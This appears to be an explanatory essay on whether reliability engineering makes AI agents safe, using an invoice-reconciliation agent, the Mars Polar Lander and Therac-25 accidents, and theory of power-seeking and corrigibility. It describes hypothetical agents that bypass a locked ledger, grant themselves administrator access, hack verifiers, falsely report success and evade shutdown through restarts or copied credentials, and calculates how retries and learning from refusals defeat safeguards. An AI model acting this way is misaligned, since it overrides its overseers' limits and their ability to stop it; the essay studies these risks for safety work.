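# Does Making AI Agents Reliable Make Them Safe? Where Reliability Engineering and Alignment Agree and Diverge

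## What reliability and alignment each ask of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a command shell or a database. Companies use agents to write software, handle customers' requests and keep accounts, often with little supervision. Reliability engineering began as a way of managing failures in industrial equipment. Applied to agents, its goal is to make them finish their tasks consistently. The goal of alignment research is to make agents pursue what their users and developers intend, within the limits those people set. The two goals are easy to confuse because an agent that makes fewer mistakes also breaks fewer things. But whether a reliable agent is also safe depends a good deal on what "reliable" and "safe" mean.

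Suppose a company has an agent that matches invoices to payments each night, marks the settled ones in the accounts database, and emails the finance manager a list of those still to pay. One night the database rejects all changes. A backup may have locked it for a few minutes, or the financial controller may have locked it for the week because auditors are working on the books. The agent receives the same error message either way.

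### What the harness adds to the model

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when software around it runs a loop that gives the model the task, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result and repeats. Engineers call that software the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight components, including tools, memory, permissions, verification and a runtime that handles checkpoints, retries and timeouts. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines it more simply, with four conditions: a loop, tools, management of what the model sees, and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying it.

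The invoice agent's tools are a document reader, a database connection and an email account. Its saved state is a running list of the invoices it has matched, so a crash at invoice 400 does not force it to start over. A retry repeats a failed database call after a pause. A fallback gives the agent another way to continue, such as a second model when the usual one is unavailable. A verifier is an automatic check that decides whether the task counts as done, perhaps by counting the invoices that have no status yet. These parts can greatly affect results. In one comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, a package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72, with the same model and the same 169 programming tasks.

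The harness also affects how the agent responds to the lock. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the agent decides whether to carry on, ask for information, check its progress or stop, while the harness governs how a run recovers from failures and when it may end. A rule to wait a minute and try again works if a backup is holding the lock, but not if a controller has locked the books for a week. In that case, a fallback that opens another way to write to the books is harmful.

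De Macedo argues for verifiers using the example of an agent that hits an obstacle and reports a success that did not happen. The remedy is ordinary code that compares the agent's report with the real state of the database. This catches a false report but misses an agent that found a way past the lock, because then every invoice really does have its status. Isolation may not help either. Gertler and colleagues point out that a correctly isolated process can still carry out an unauthorised, destructive operation inside its own workspace, which for the invoice agent is the accounts database.

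Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that those assumptions go stale as models improve. A company that counted on its agent being unable to get around the lock would have made such an assumption.

### Reliability, alignment, safety, misuse and power-seeking

Reliability is how dependably an agent performs its intended function across repeated runs, changed conditions and faults. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded severity of failures. They deliberately use "safety" narrowly to mean the last of these, and leave out value alignment. Others use "reliable" more narrowly. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes it from "robust" in the discussion under *Are there lessons from high-reliability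 engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), with the example of a car that might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and nearly useless in cold rain. Similarly, the invoice agent could be reliable on nights when nobody locks the database but fail when someone does.

Alignment is the degree to which an agent pursues what its users and developers intend, within the limits they set. An aligned agent can still make mistakes. If it tries to match each payment to the right invoice and confuses two suppliers with similar names, it has failed at the task without departing from the intended aim. (Talk of an agent's aims is shorthand for what its behaviour works towards, and implies nothing about an inner life.)

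Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever its cause. Reliability engineers rate a risk by its consequence and its probability over some period. By that measure, an agent that sends a blank email one night in ten may be safer than one that wipes the ledger one night in a thousand. A former ExxonMobil engineer explains this way of rating risk in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

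Misuse is harm a person causes by directing an agent to a harmful end, as when a bookkeeper has the invoice agent approve bills from a company that does not exist. Power-seeking is gaining access, resources or freedom from control beyond what the people who set the task intended. The invoice agent would be doing this if it gave itself a permanent administrator's account so that no future lock could stop it. It could do so without any desire for power, because the account makes it more likely to finish tomorrow's reconciliation.

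Reliability, alignment and safety can each occur alone. An agent that completes the reconciliation every night of the year, getting around the controller's lock whenever there is one, is reliable by any measure that counts completed reconciliations. It is not aligned, and it is not safe, because it has altered the books in the middle of an audit. A second agent stops at the lock and writes to the controller, as everyone would wish, but on ordinary nights it mixes up suppliers so often that the company pays some invoices twice. That agent is aligned, but neither reliable nor safe. The company might also run a bad agent on a throwaway copy of the accounts and let nobody act on its output. That agent tries to get past locks and gets half its matches wrong, but it does no harm, because the company's precautions provide all the safety.

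### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest form of the claim is that an agent that reliably performs its function will do no unacceptable harm. One clear counterexample would refute this, and the agent that gets around the lock looks like one. A defender can reply that altering books under audit was never part of the intended function, so the agent was not reliable after all. This reply works, but it makes alignment part of the definition of reliability. Retries, fallbacks and verifiers are then no longer enough to make an agent reliable, because someone still has to make the agent leave the books alone when the controller has locked them.

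A weaker claim is that more reliability usually brings more safety. Refuting it would take evidence about how often this happens, not a single counterexample. Whether it holds also depends on what else changes. If the company improves the agent and changes nothing else, double payments fall. If the company responds to the improvement by letting the agent send payments itself, and the finance manager stops reading the nightly email, harm on a typical night may fall while harm on the worst possible night rises.

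People also claim that reliability work and alignment work are largely the same. On a loose reading of "alignment" this is trivially true, because developers intend their agents to be competent, so every gain in competence is a gain in alignment. One can test the claim only by looking at individual fixes. Code that compares the agent's report with the database serves both aims. Allowing more retries serves reliability. A rule that the agent must ask a person before it writes to a locked period serves alignment, but lowers the share of nights on which the job gets done. Even if the two kinds of work overlap almost entirely, reliability work could still leave out the one part that prevents a disaster, so the claim does not establish that reliability is enough.

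### Safety as engineering quality

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, treat AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) as a tool that people can control with means they largely already have. They distinguish accidents, misuse and misalignment, and most of the defences they propose lie outside the model. Fail-safes put a system into a harmless state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a threshold. Least privilege means granting no more access than a task needs, so on this view the invoice agent should never have had the means to get around the lock.

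Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the adoption process to filter out agents that behave badly. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. They consider deception by a model an engineering problem too, though an important one.

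Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the whole system around the agent, including the parts meant to stop it, such as circuit breakers. A circuit breaker makes an agent finish its task less often, so they are not claiming that a reliable agent is a safe one.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, comes closer to merging the two fields. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak describes safety and alignment as capabilities of AI systems and defines alignment as "robust reasonable compliance". An aligned system follows the letter of its specification where it is clear and the spirit elsewhere, even when an adversary supplies part of the input. For high stakes, Barak wants compliance to any required number of "nines" (99.9% is three nines), a measure used by reliability engineers.

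Barak admits that nobody knows how to achieve this, and rejects the idea that safety will come by default. Commercial aviation has reached about seven nines, or one fatal accident in some 16 million flights, but that took decades. Barak also grants that someone could write a specification that demands maximum harm, and perfect compliance with it would not make an AI safe. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), Barak saw more capable models becoming more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. That favours the modest claim about tendencies, but Barak presents it as intuition and labels the graphs fake in the title.

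### Reliability as a capability that serves any aim

On the rival view, reliability serves whatever aim the agent or its user happens to have. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, illustrates this with a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may have poor aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore them. Better aim would fix the first problem but make the second more deadly. A reader objected that the essay stretched the concept of misalignment, since any bug departs from ideal behaviour. The reader argued that alignment was worth studying because it named a new kind of failure, in which a machine acts as if it were hostile. The objection has some force against the essay's milder examples, such as made-up answers, but not against the drone example. The same reasoning applies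 to misuse, since a reliable invoice agent is more useful to an embezzler than an erratic one.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough. Byrnes replies that those practices start from knowing exactly what a thing should do in every situation that matters, and nobody can write that down for an AI that founds and runs a company. Long lists of prohibitions do not help, because a capable system will find loopholes in the letter of the list. If developers could get it to follow the spirit, a single line would be enough. Byrnes still considers engineering rigour the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time, but nobody yet knows how to apply it to this kind of AI.

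The engineer writing for MIRI worries about hidden failures, which go unnoticed in normal operation, like a flat spare tyre. Training a model to pass tests for deception may also make it better at deceiving the testers, which would hide failures that operators could otherwise see. Persistence also gives models more opportunities for unwanted actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had paused internal use of a long-running model after failures that its tests had missed.

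Both camps would remove the invoice agent's ability to unlock the database. They disagree about how much to infer from a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an agent to earn wider authority by behaving well in less critical work. Byrnes expects the conditions that matter most to differ from any that people can safely test. Three hundred nights without incident are indeed weak evidence of what the agent will do on the night of the audit, unless someone has tested it by locking the database on purpose. Good auditing of an invoice agent would include that test, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for an agent that runs a company.

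### Four combinations

Crossing reliability with alignment gives four kinds of invoice agent, each with its typical harm.

| | Aligned | Not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | Finishes on ordinary nights, stops at the controller's lock and reports it. Typical harm: a mistaken or malicious instruction that the agent carries out well because no limit rules it out. | Finishes every night, past the lock if need be. Typical harm: repeated overstepping that looks like good work. |
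| **Unreliable** | Respects the lock but mixes up suppliers. Typical harm: accidents, such as double payments and lost records. | Tries to get past the lock and breaks off halfway. Typical harm: erratic damage, which the agent's own errors often cut short. |

Reliability work moves an agent from the lower row to the upper. A retry or a fallback does not in itself move the agent from the right-hand column to the left, and an agent that starts in the lower right may do more harm after the improvement than before. Both properties come in degrees, and one agent can belong in different cells on different tasks. We don't yet know how often agents fall in the right-hand column, or whether ordinary reliability work happens to shift them out of it.

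### What each kind of evidence can contribute

One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that reliability is enough to make an agent safe. Theory can show how a system could do harm while every part works as designed, or why persistence might lead an agent to resist being stopped, but not how often either happens. Controlled experiments can deliberately put a barrier in an agent's way and change one thing at a time, though the setting is artificial and a model may recognise it as a test. Incident reports establish that something has happened in real use. They seldom include the number of uneventful runs, and many exist only because a company chose to publish them.

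Benchmarks are more relevant to the claim about tendencies because they give rates for many models on the same tasks, but those tasks may not include any safeguards that matter. Threat reports describe what malicious users attempted and where an agent's errors hindered them, but they cover only users who were caught.

To find out whether reliability work and alignment work are the same, researchers have to track the effects of particular fixes. They can use training studies to trace how a reward for persistence or for passing checks changes an agent's behaviour elsewhere, though usually on a smaller scale than a developer's full training run. They can use accident reports and tests of safeguards to learn whether one repair served both aims in one system. They can also observe supervisors while agents are in use, since a test of the agent alone would not show that the finance manager had stopped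 reading the nightly email.

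## Why a reliable system can be unsafe: safety engineering and the arithmetic of retries

Engineers were arguing about whether reliable systems are safe long before anyone built an AI agent. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in computer-controlled systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2016) that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." She considers the belief that reliable systems are safe to be one of the most widespread in engineering.

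Engineers judge reliability against specified requirements, but a system is unsafe if it can cause an unacceptable loss, whether or not the requirements mention that loss. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule for years while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area is reliable but unsafe.

Leveson separates requirements, which come from a system's mission, from constraints, which limit how the system may pursue it. The plant's requirement is to make chemicals, and one of its constraints is not to poison bystanders. For the invoice agent, matching payments is a requirement and leaving locked books alone is a constraint. A company that measures the agent by completed reconciliations checks only the requirement.

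Requirements and constraints can conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it bursts, because the pressure inside is higher. The best protections against accidentally detonating a nuclear bomb also make it less likely to detonate when intended. A designer may have to choose whether a system should retreat to a harmless state when something goes wrong or carry on at greater risk. Engineers who give an agent many retries and fallbacks have largely chosen in advance that it should carry on.

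Some organisational researchers are more optimistic. They cite aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents, as "high reliability organizations" that others could copy. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that these organisations have unusual advantages. A carrier in peacetime can easily cancel flights in bad weather because its main goal is to launch and land aircraft safely. Elsewhere, safety competes with production, and staff can meet production goals very reliably while compromising safety.

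### An accident without a broken part

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The craft sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to work out the probable cause from tests of similar hardware. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, explains this cause in *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* (2000).

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of contact, or the lander might tip over. But the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, which usually produced a brief false signal. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and counted two positive readings in a row as a landing, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always registered. It stored that result and stopped the engines at 40 metres, the first point at which it was allowed to. The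 lander hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4, according to Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. The noise from the legs was normal, and the software did what its specification required. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

Some of the features that contributed to the crash were meant to make the lander more reliable. Any one leg could trigger the shutdown, so that a dead sensor would not leave the engines running, but this also meant that a false signal from any of the three legs could stop them early. In two tests on a later lander of similar design, JPL found that one leg in the first test and two in the second would have done so. The software started reading the sensors long before it needed them because sudden changes in processor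 load had caused trouble on other missions. It also checked automatically for faulty sensors at 40 metres, but the sensors would have passed because by then they were working correctly and only the stored result was wrong. Engineers corrected the later lander's software with a single line that cleared the old result.

### A faulty machine that failed safe

The Therac-20 was a radiation therapy machine with a serious software bug that hurt nobody. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how a physicist at the University of Chicago found it. Whenever a new class of students started using the machine, fuses blew and shut it down, sometimes three times a week. The students were editing treatment settings in unusual ways, and some of those edits triggered the bug. The machine was unreliable in their hands but fail-safe, because separate electrical circuits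 monitored the beam and kept it from turning on when this happened.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, used some of the same software in a newer model, the Therac-25, but left out many of the hardware protections. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that the company took this record as evidence of safety. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine massively overdosed six people. Two of them, patients at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, died from overdoses caused by the bug that had only blown fuses in Chicago.

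The Therac-25's software contained coding errors, unlike the Mars lander's. Leveson and Turner consider such errors unusual in computer-related accidents. Better code would have spared the patients in Tyler, but so would the older machine's circuits, even with the bug still in place.

The Therac-25 also had a retry key, which made it easy to override a stop before anyone knew the reason for it. *The Operator Interface*, a companion text to the 1993 investigation, describes how the operator could resume treatment with a single keypress after a stop that the machine classed as minor, up to five times before a full reset. Such stops were common: a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 on some days, and an operator involved in an overdose testified to having become insensitive to them. In Tyler in March 1986, the machine stopped and displayed a dose far below the one prescribed, so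 the operator pressed the key. The patient had already received a massive overdose and was getting up to find help when the operator restarted the treatment.

### Would a better specification settle the matter?

A defender of reliability can argue that neither the Mars lander nor the invoice agent that gets around the lock was ever reliable, since no sensible specification lets a lander switch off its engines in mid-air. On this view, engineers should write the hazard into the specification and count it as a failure like any other. Some standard terminology comes close to this. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats reliability and safety as attributes of a broader property, dependability, so a system with every attribute of dependability is safe by definition.

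The Mars lander is a good test of this reply because its engineers had written a rule that covered the hazard. The system-level requirements prohibited using the touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground. JPL found that the software specification omitted this clause, although it included the related requirements. As a result, the software was not tested against the clause. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) adds that the sensors were wired incorrectly during the system test, and nobody repeated the test with the right wiring.

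So the reply is correct about the lander as a whole, which broke one of its own requirements. Casani, who chaired JPL's review board, accordingly told Congress that the software was "not properly implemented". But the software would have passed a test against the specification its programmers had. Engineers knew that the legs could produce false signals, but neither the original clause nor the programmers' specification mentioned them.

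Such gaps are common. Leveson traces nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements. One study Leveson cites examined 387 software errors found in testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The dangerous ones came mostly from differences between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. An agent instructed in everyday language has a much less complete specification than a spacecraft. A user who asks it to reconcile the invoices is unlikely to list every lock it must respect.

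Counting hazards as failures also doesn't resolve the conflict between stopping and continuing. If a chemical plant records a precautionary shutdown and a toxic release as one failure each, the failure rate gives its manager no reason to prefer the shutdown. Engineers would still have to weight failures by severity, which brings back the distinction between reliability and safety.

The reply works for the lander, as for the invoice agent, only if we widen what counts as reliability. But the coding errors in the Therac-25 show that Leveson goes too far in the other direction when she asserts that more reliable software will have little effect on safety. An aircraft cannot simply stop in flight, so reliability and safety are nearly the same thing for its engines. Even if reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, the two may still tend strongly to rise together.

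### What retries do for a task

Suppose a task has n steps, and each step works with probability p, independently of the others. The task succeeds only if every step works, so its probability of success is p^n. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would therefore complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time.

Now let the harness repeat a failed step up to r times. The step fails only if all r + 1 attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(r+1). The whole task therefore succeeds with probability:

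(1 − (1 − p)^(r+1))^n

One retry raises the success rate of each step from 95% to 99.75%, and that of the 20-step task from 36% to about 95%. Probably few other changes to an agent improve reliability as much for so little work.

In practice the gain is usually smaller. The harness has to detect that a step has failed, and repeating the step must not make things worse. If the bank carries out a payment but its confirmation gets lost, a retry pays the supplier twice. Retries also work only on faults that soon go away, such as a brief database lock during a backup.

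The formula applies equally to legitimate use and misuse. If a 20-step fraud has the same odds at each step, one retry per step also raises its chance of success from 36% to 95%.

Whether retries reduce harm overall depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent is given 1,000 tasks, of which 990 are harmless if completed and 10 are harmful. Without retries, about 635 of the harmless tasks break off partway and about 4 of the harmful ones succeed. With one retry per step, only about 48 harmless tasks break off, but 9 or 10 harmful ones succeed. If a broken-off harmless task does some damage and a failed harmful task does none, retries reduce total harm unless a completed harmful task is more than 99 times as damaging as a broken-off harmless one. This threshold is the ratio of harmless tasks to harmful ones, so it stays the same for any p, n or r. Retries will therefore probably reduce total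 harm when the agent can do little damage, but the same improvement in the success rate may increase it when one bad run could be a disaster.

### What retries do to a safeguard

The formula for a single step also applies to a step the agent should not be able to take. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts to get past it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k fail is 0.99^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^k. That is 1% for one attempt, about 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. The chance is the same if 500 agents each try once instead of one agent trying 500 times.

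However, attempts are often not independent. If a safeguard always responds to a request in the same way, an agent gains nothing by repeating it. Suppose the safeguard has no gap in nine situations out of ten, and in the tenth each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past it. The average chance on a first attempt is still 1%, but retrying can never raise the overall chance above 10%, because every attempt fails in the other nine situations.

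Learning has the opposite effect. An error message may reveal which rule blocked the agent, and the agent can then try something else. Suppose the chance of getting through is 1% on the first attempt, 2% on the second, 3% on the third, and so on. The chance that at least one attempt gets through then reaches about 43% after only ten attempts. All these inputs are illustrative, not measured, but they show how much the overall chance depends on the relation between one attempt and the next.

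| Attempts | Independent attempts | Gap in one situation in ten | Agent learns from each refusal |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 43% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% | 90% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 100% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% | 100% |

A developer who reports that a safeguard stops 99% of attempts has left out how many attempts an agent can make and what it can learn from a refusal. Limiting the number of attempts is often easier than improving the safeguard. If attempts are independent, ending the run after three refusals keeps the agent's chance of getting through to about 3%. To keep that chance to 1% over 500 attempts, the safeguard would have to let through only about one attempt in 50,000.

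How much a second safeguard helps depends on whether it fails independently of the first. Two safeguards that each stop 99% of attempts let through one in 10,000 if they fail independently, but as many as one in 100 if the same trick defeats both. The Therac-25's manufacturer told a hospital that a modification had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson suspects that the company got this figure by multiplying the failure rate of a switch by those of other protections, and criticises such calculations for assuming independence and leaving out the software. The hospital relied on the figure when it wrongly ruled out an overdose.

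### When the verifier can be wrong

Many harnesses let an agent keep trying until a verifier accepts the result. Suppose each try has a chance h of passing because the work is right and a chance c of passing even though it is wrong. These false passes include honest mistakes that the verifier misses and reward hacking, in which the agent satisfies the check without doing the work. Otherwise, the try fails and the agent starts again.

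Suppose an agent retries until it passes the verifier, and each try has a chance h of a correct pass and c of a false one. The chance that the first pass comes on the first try and is false is c. For the second try it is c(1 − h − c), for the third c(1 − h − c)², and so on. These add up to c/(h + c), the overall chance that the first pass is false. A verifier with c = 1% seems strict, and on a task that the agent gets right half the time, only about 2% of passes are false. On a hard task with h = 1%, half of them are. On an impossible task h is zero, so every pass is false.

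Retries increase the number of false passes, even though the share of passes that are false on a given task stays the same. On the impossible task, the chance of passing rises from 1% with one try to 63% with 100 tries. These figures match those for the safeguard because the verifier is a safeguard against false completion, and each retry is another attempt to get past it. An agent that learns from its failed tries what the verifier checks will have an even higher chance of passing, and in experiments, agents have cheated on impossible tasks.

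The effect is easy to miss in an average. Take 100 tasks, of which 95 have h = 50% and five are impossible. If the agent gets one try at each, about 48 tasks pass, and one of those passes is false. With up to 100 tries, about 98 pass, and five are false. The company sees its completion rate double, but more than half of the false passes now come from the five impossible tasks, and a manager who spot-checks results at random will seldom pick one of those tasks.

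A stricter verifier that reduces c to 0.1% lowers the share of passes on the hard task that are false from 50% to 9%, and the chance that the impossible task passes within 100 tries from 63% to about 10%. But any pass on the impossible task would still be false. The agent also needs a way to end the run by reporting that the task cannot be done, and the company has to accept that report without counting it against the agent.

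### Neutral and protective measures

Retries, fallbacks, saved progress and better tools make an agent more likely to succeed at whatever it attempts, whether its aim is good or bad.

Limits on attempts, permissions that the agent cannot change, and stops that only a person can lift protect against harm. They also reduce the number of completed tasks, because they sometimes halt work that would have turned out fine. They have to be independent of what they guard against, as the Therac-20's circuits were independent of its software.

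A verifier can be neutral or protective, depending on what it checks. One that only counts the invoices that have a status is neutral, but one that also confirms that no record in the locked period has changed enforces a constraint. Code that undoes a half-finished change also protects the books, whatever the agent was trying to do, as long as the agent cannot switch it off.

Protective measures can themselves cause harm. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Stopping can also cause harm. Leveson notes that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing, though not make the opposite decision. Aborting is almost always safe at sea, where there is little other traffic, but at a busy airport, pilots who aborted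 a landing have come too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway.

The invoice agent also needs a safe place to stop. If it halts at the lock with half the invoices marked as settled, someone may pay the other half again. The company can prevent this by saving the agent's progress and making partial changes reversible, both ordinary reliability work.

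## Why a persistent agent may resist being stopped: the theory of instrumental goals

A safe stopping point is useful only if the agent stops there. In the earlier retry calculations, we assumed that an agent tries again because its harness makes it. A more capable agent may also work out what could keep it from finishing, including a person switching it off.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) illustrates the problem with a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so if it chooses whatever actions lead to the most chess, it will act to stay on, even if nobody programmed it with a survival instinct. It will also gather resources that help it play. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteract them.

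The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom argues that a wide range of final goals lead to the same instrumental ones, including staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged and acquiring resources. An agent can pursue these without having an urge to, just as most people file a tax return only because not filing would disrupt their other plans.

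Bostrom qualifies the theory by noting that software can copy itself, so an agent may have no reason to protect one process if another will carry on with the same goal. He also notes that gathering more resources is not always worthwhile. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check endlessly that it had really made 32, but only as long as it had no better use for them.

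Running until the last invoice is processed and keeping its database password would help the invoice agent finish the reconciliation, just as the permanent administrator's account would.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it immediately. If it goes right, it can end the game with a cherry or an apple. These three endings can be ranked in six ways, and a fruit comes first in four of them, so a player that always gets its top-ranked ending goes right in four of the six cases.

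The theorem applies to a finite Markov decision process, a model with a limited number of situations, or states, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function R gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, over many reward functions:

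POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the distant future matters most, a state that leads to only one ending has a power of 1/2. With two endings to choose from, the power is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4. Shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave, so its power is 1/2.

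Turner and colleagues consider every way of reassigning the values of any reward function among states. Their main result is that if an agent could settle in several lasting states, including shutdown, then at least as many reassignments make it optimal to end up in another state as in shutdown. They conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments.

The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, acts optimally and cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. It also counts every reshuffling equally, and this assumption matters most for the invoice agent. Its developers choose the reward function deliberately, so they can give the highest reward to stopping at the controller's lock and reporting it, even though that is one arrangement among very many. Turner and colleagues grant that designers try to specify good rewards, but answer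 that it may be hard to find ones that avoid the problem. The theorem therefore gives good reason to worry about a goal written without considering stops, but much less reason to worry about one that covers them correctly.

Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. They require only that an agent be "retargetable", meaning that changes to its settings can redirect it from one outcome to several others. Their theorem covers far more systems, including a player that picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random and so survives two times in three. But we can infer less about each agent it covers, since this random player would do nothing to get around an obstacle.

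Philosophers have questioned how much follows from these results. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems support a strong enough claim to show that AI agents would disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is a convergent goal, but suggests that it will predict behaviour best when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a cost to any goal, concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction." An invoice agent with one database and one email account may have some reason to avoid being stopped, but one too weak to affect what it does.

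### Systems that engineers make hard to stop

Engineers deliberately build much of what Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Automatic restart keeps an agent running after a crash. Failover moves its work to a second machine, and Bostrom similarly thinks that copies could make the survival of any one process unimportant. Saved state preserves the agent's task and progress, and stored credentials preserve its access. A verifier that keeps checking finished work resembles the agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips.

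Suppose the financial controller notices the invoice agent writing to the books during the audit and kills its process. A monitoring program classifies this as a crash and restarts the agent on another machine. The agent loads the list of matched invoices, logs in with the stored password and carries on. The controller has failed to stop the agent, although nothing in the system chose to resist. A simple fix is for the harness to record that a person ended the run, and for the monitoring program to check that record before restarting anything.

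An agent that chooses to avoid being stopped is harder to fix than one that is restarted automatically. Engineers can switch off the restart mechanisms they have built, and the monitoring program will not look for a new way to restart the agent. An agent that predicts the effects of its actions might look for one, because it chooses actions for their effect on the task. Omohundro expects such systems to treat barriers as problems to solve.

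To test whether an agent is resisting a stop or is only being restarted by its monitoring program, one could tell it that a colleague will finish the reconciliation if it stops. The program would still restart the agent, but an agent that resisted only so that the task would get done would no longer have a reason to. The distinction is harder to draw when an agent can edit its own harness. Reliability work does not give such an agent a reason to resist, but it can provide the means, because the agent can use features that engineers added to handle crashes to avoid being stopped. For example, it might schedule restarts or copy its password elsewhere.

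### Corrigibility and the size of the reward for stopping

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) says that such an agent must at least tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must preserve people's ability to correct it and any new agents it creates. Simple programs are easy to stop, but stopping an agent becomes difficult when it is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown button or talking people out of pressing it.

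Designers could reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent then has a reason to prevent the press if the reward is too low, and a reason to cause it if the reward is too high.

Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down on request is worth s, and there is an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected payoff is 5 + s/2. If it can disable the button by losing 1, it is guaranteed 9, which is better when s is below 8. If it can provoke someone into pressing the button, also by losing 1, it is guaranteed s − 1, which is better when s is above 12. Between 8 and 12, the agent does best to leave the button alone. This range narrows as the penalty for interfering falls, and with no penalty it shrinks to s = 10.

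At exactly 10 the agent is indifferent, so it does not resist the button. But it has no reason to use resources to repair a broken button, which a corrigible agent should do. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) considers making shutdown the agent's goal instead. Such an agent would press its own off button if it had access to it. If only people can press the button, the agent may behave badly to make them do so.

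Soares and colleagues expect an agent to look for loopholes in any penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, just as Byrnes expects it to look for loopholes in lists of prohibitions. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They want an agent that has no incentive to deceive or to block the button, but they did not find a design that met all their conditions.

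### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, try to create a reason to accept correction by making the agent unsure what its user wants. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. It aims at whatever is best for that person. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, asking is never worse than the alternatives. Its advantage over the better of them is

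min{chance of a good outcome × average benefit, chance of a bad outcome × average loss}

Take an action that is worth +10 if it turns out well and −20 if it turns out badly. Switching off is worth 0.

| Chance of the bad outcome | Act at once | Ask first | Advantage of asking over acting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | −2 | 6 | 8 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

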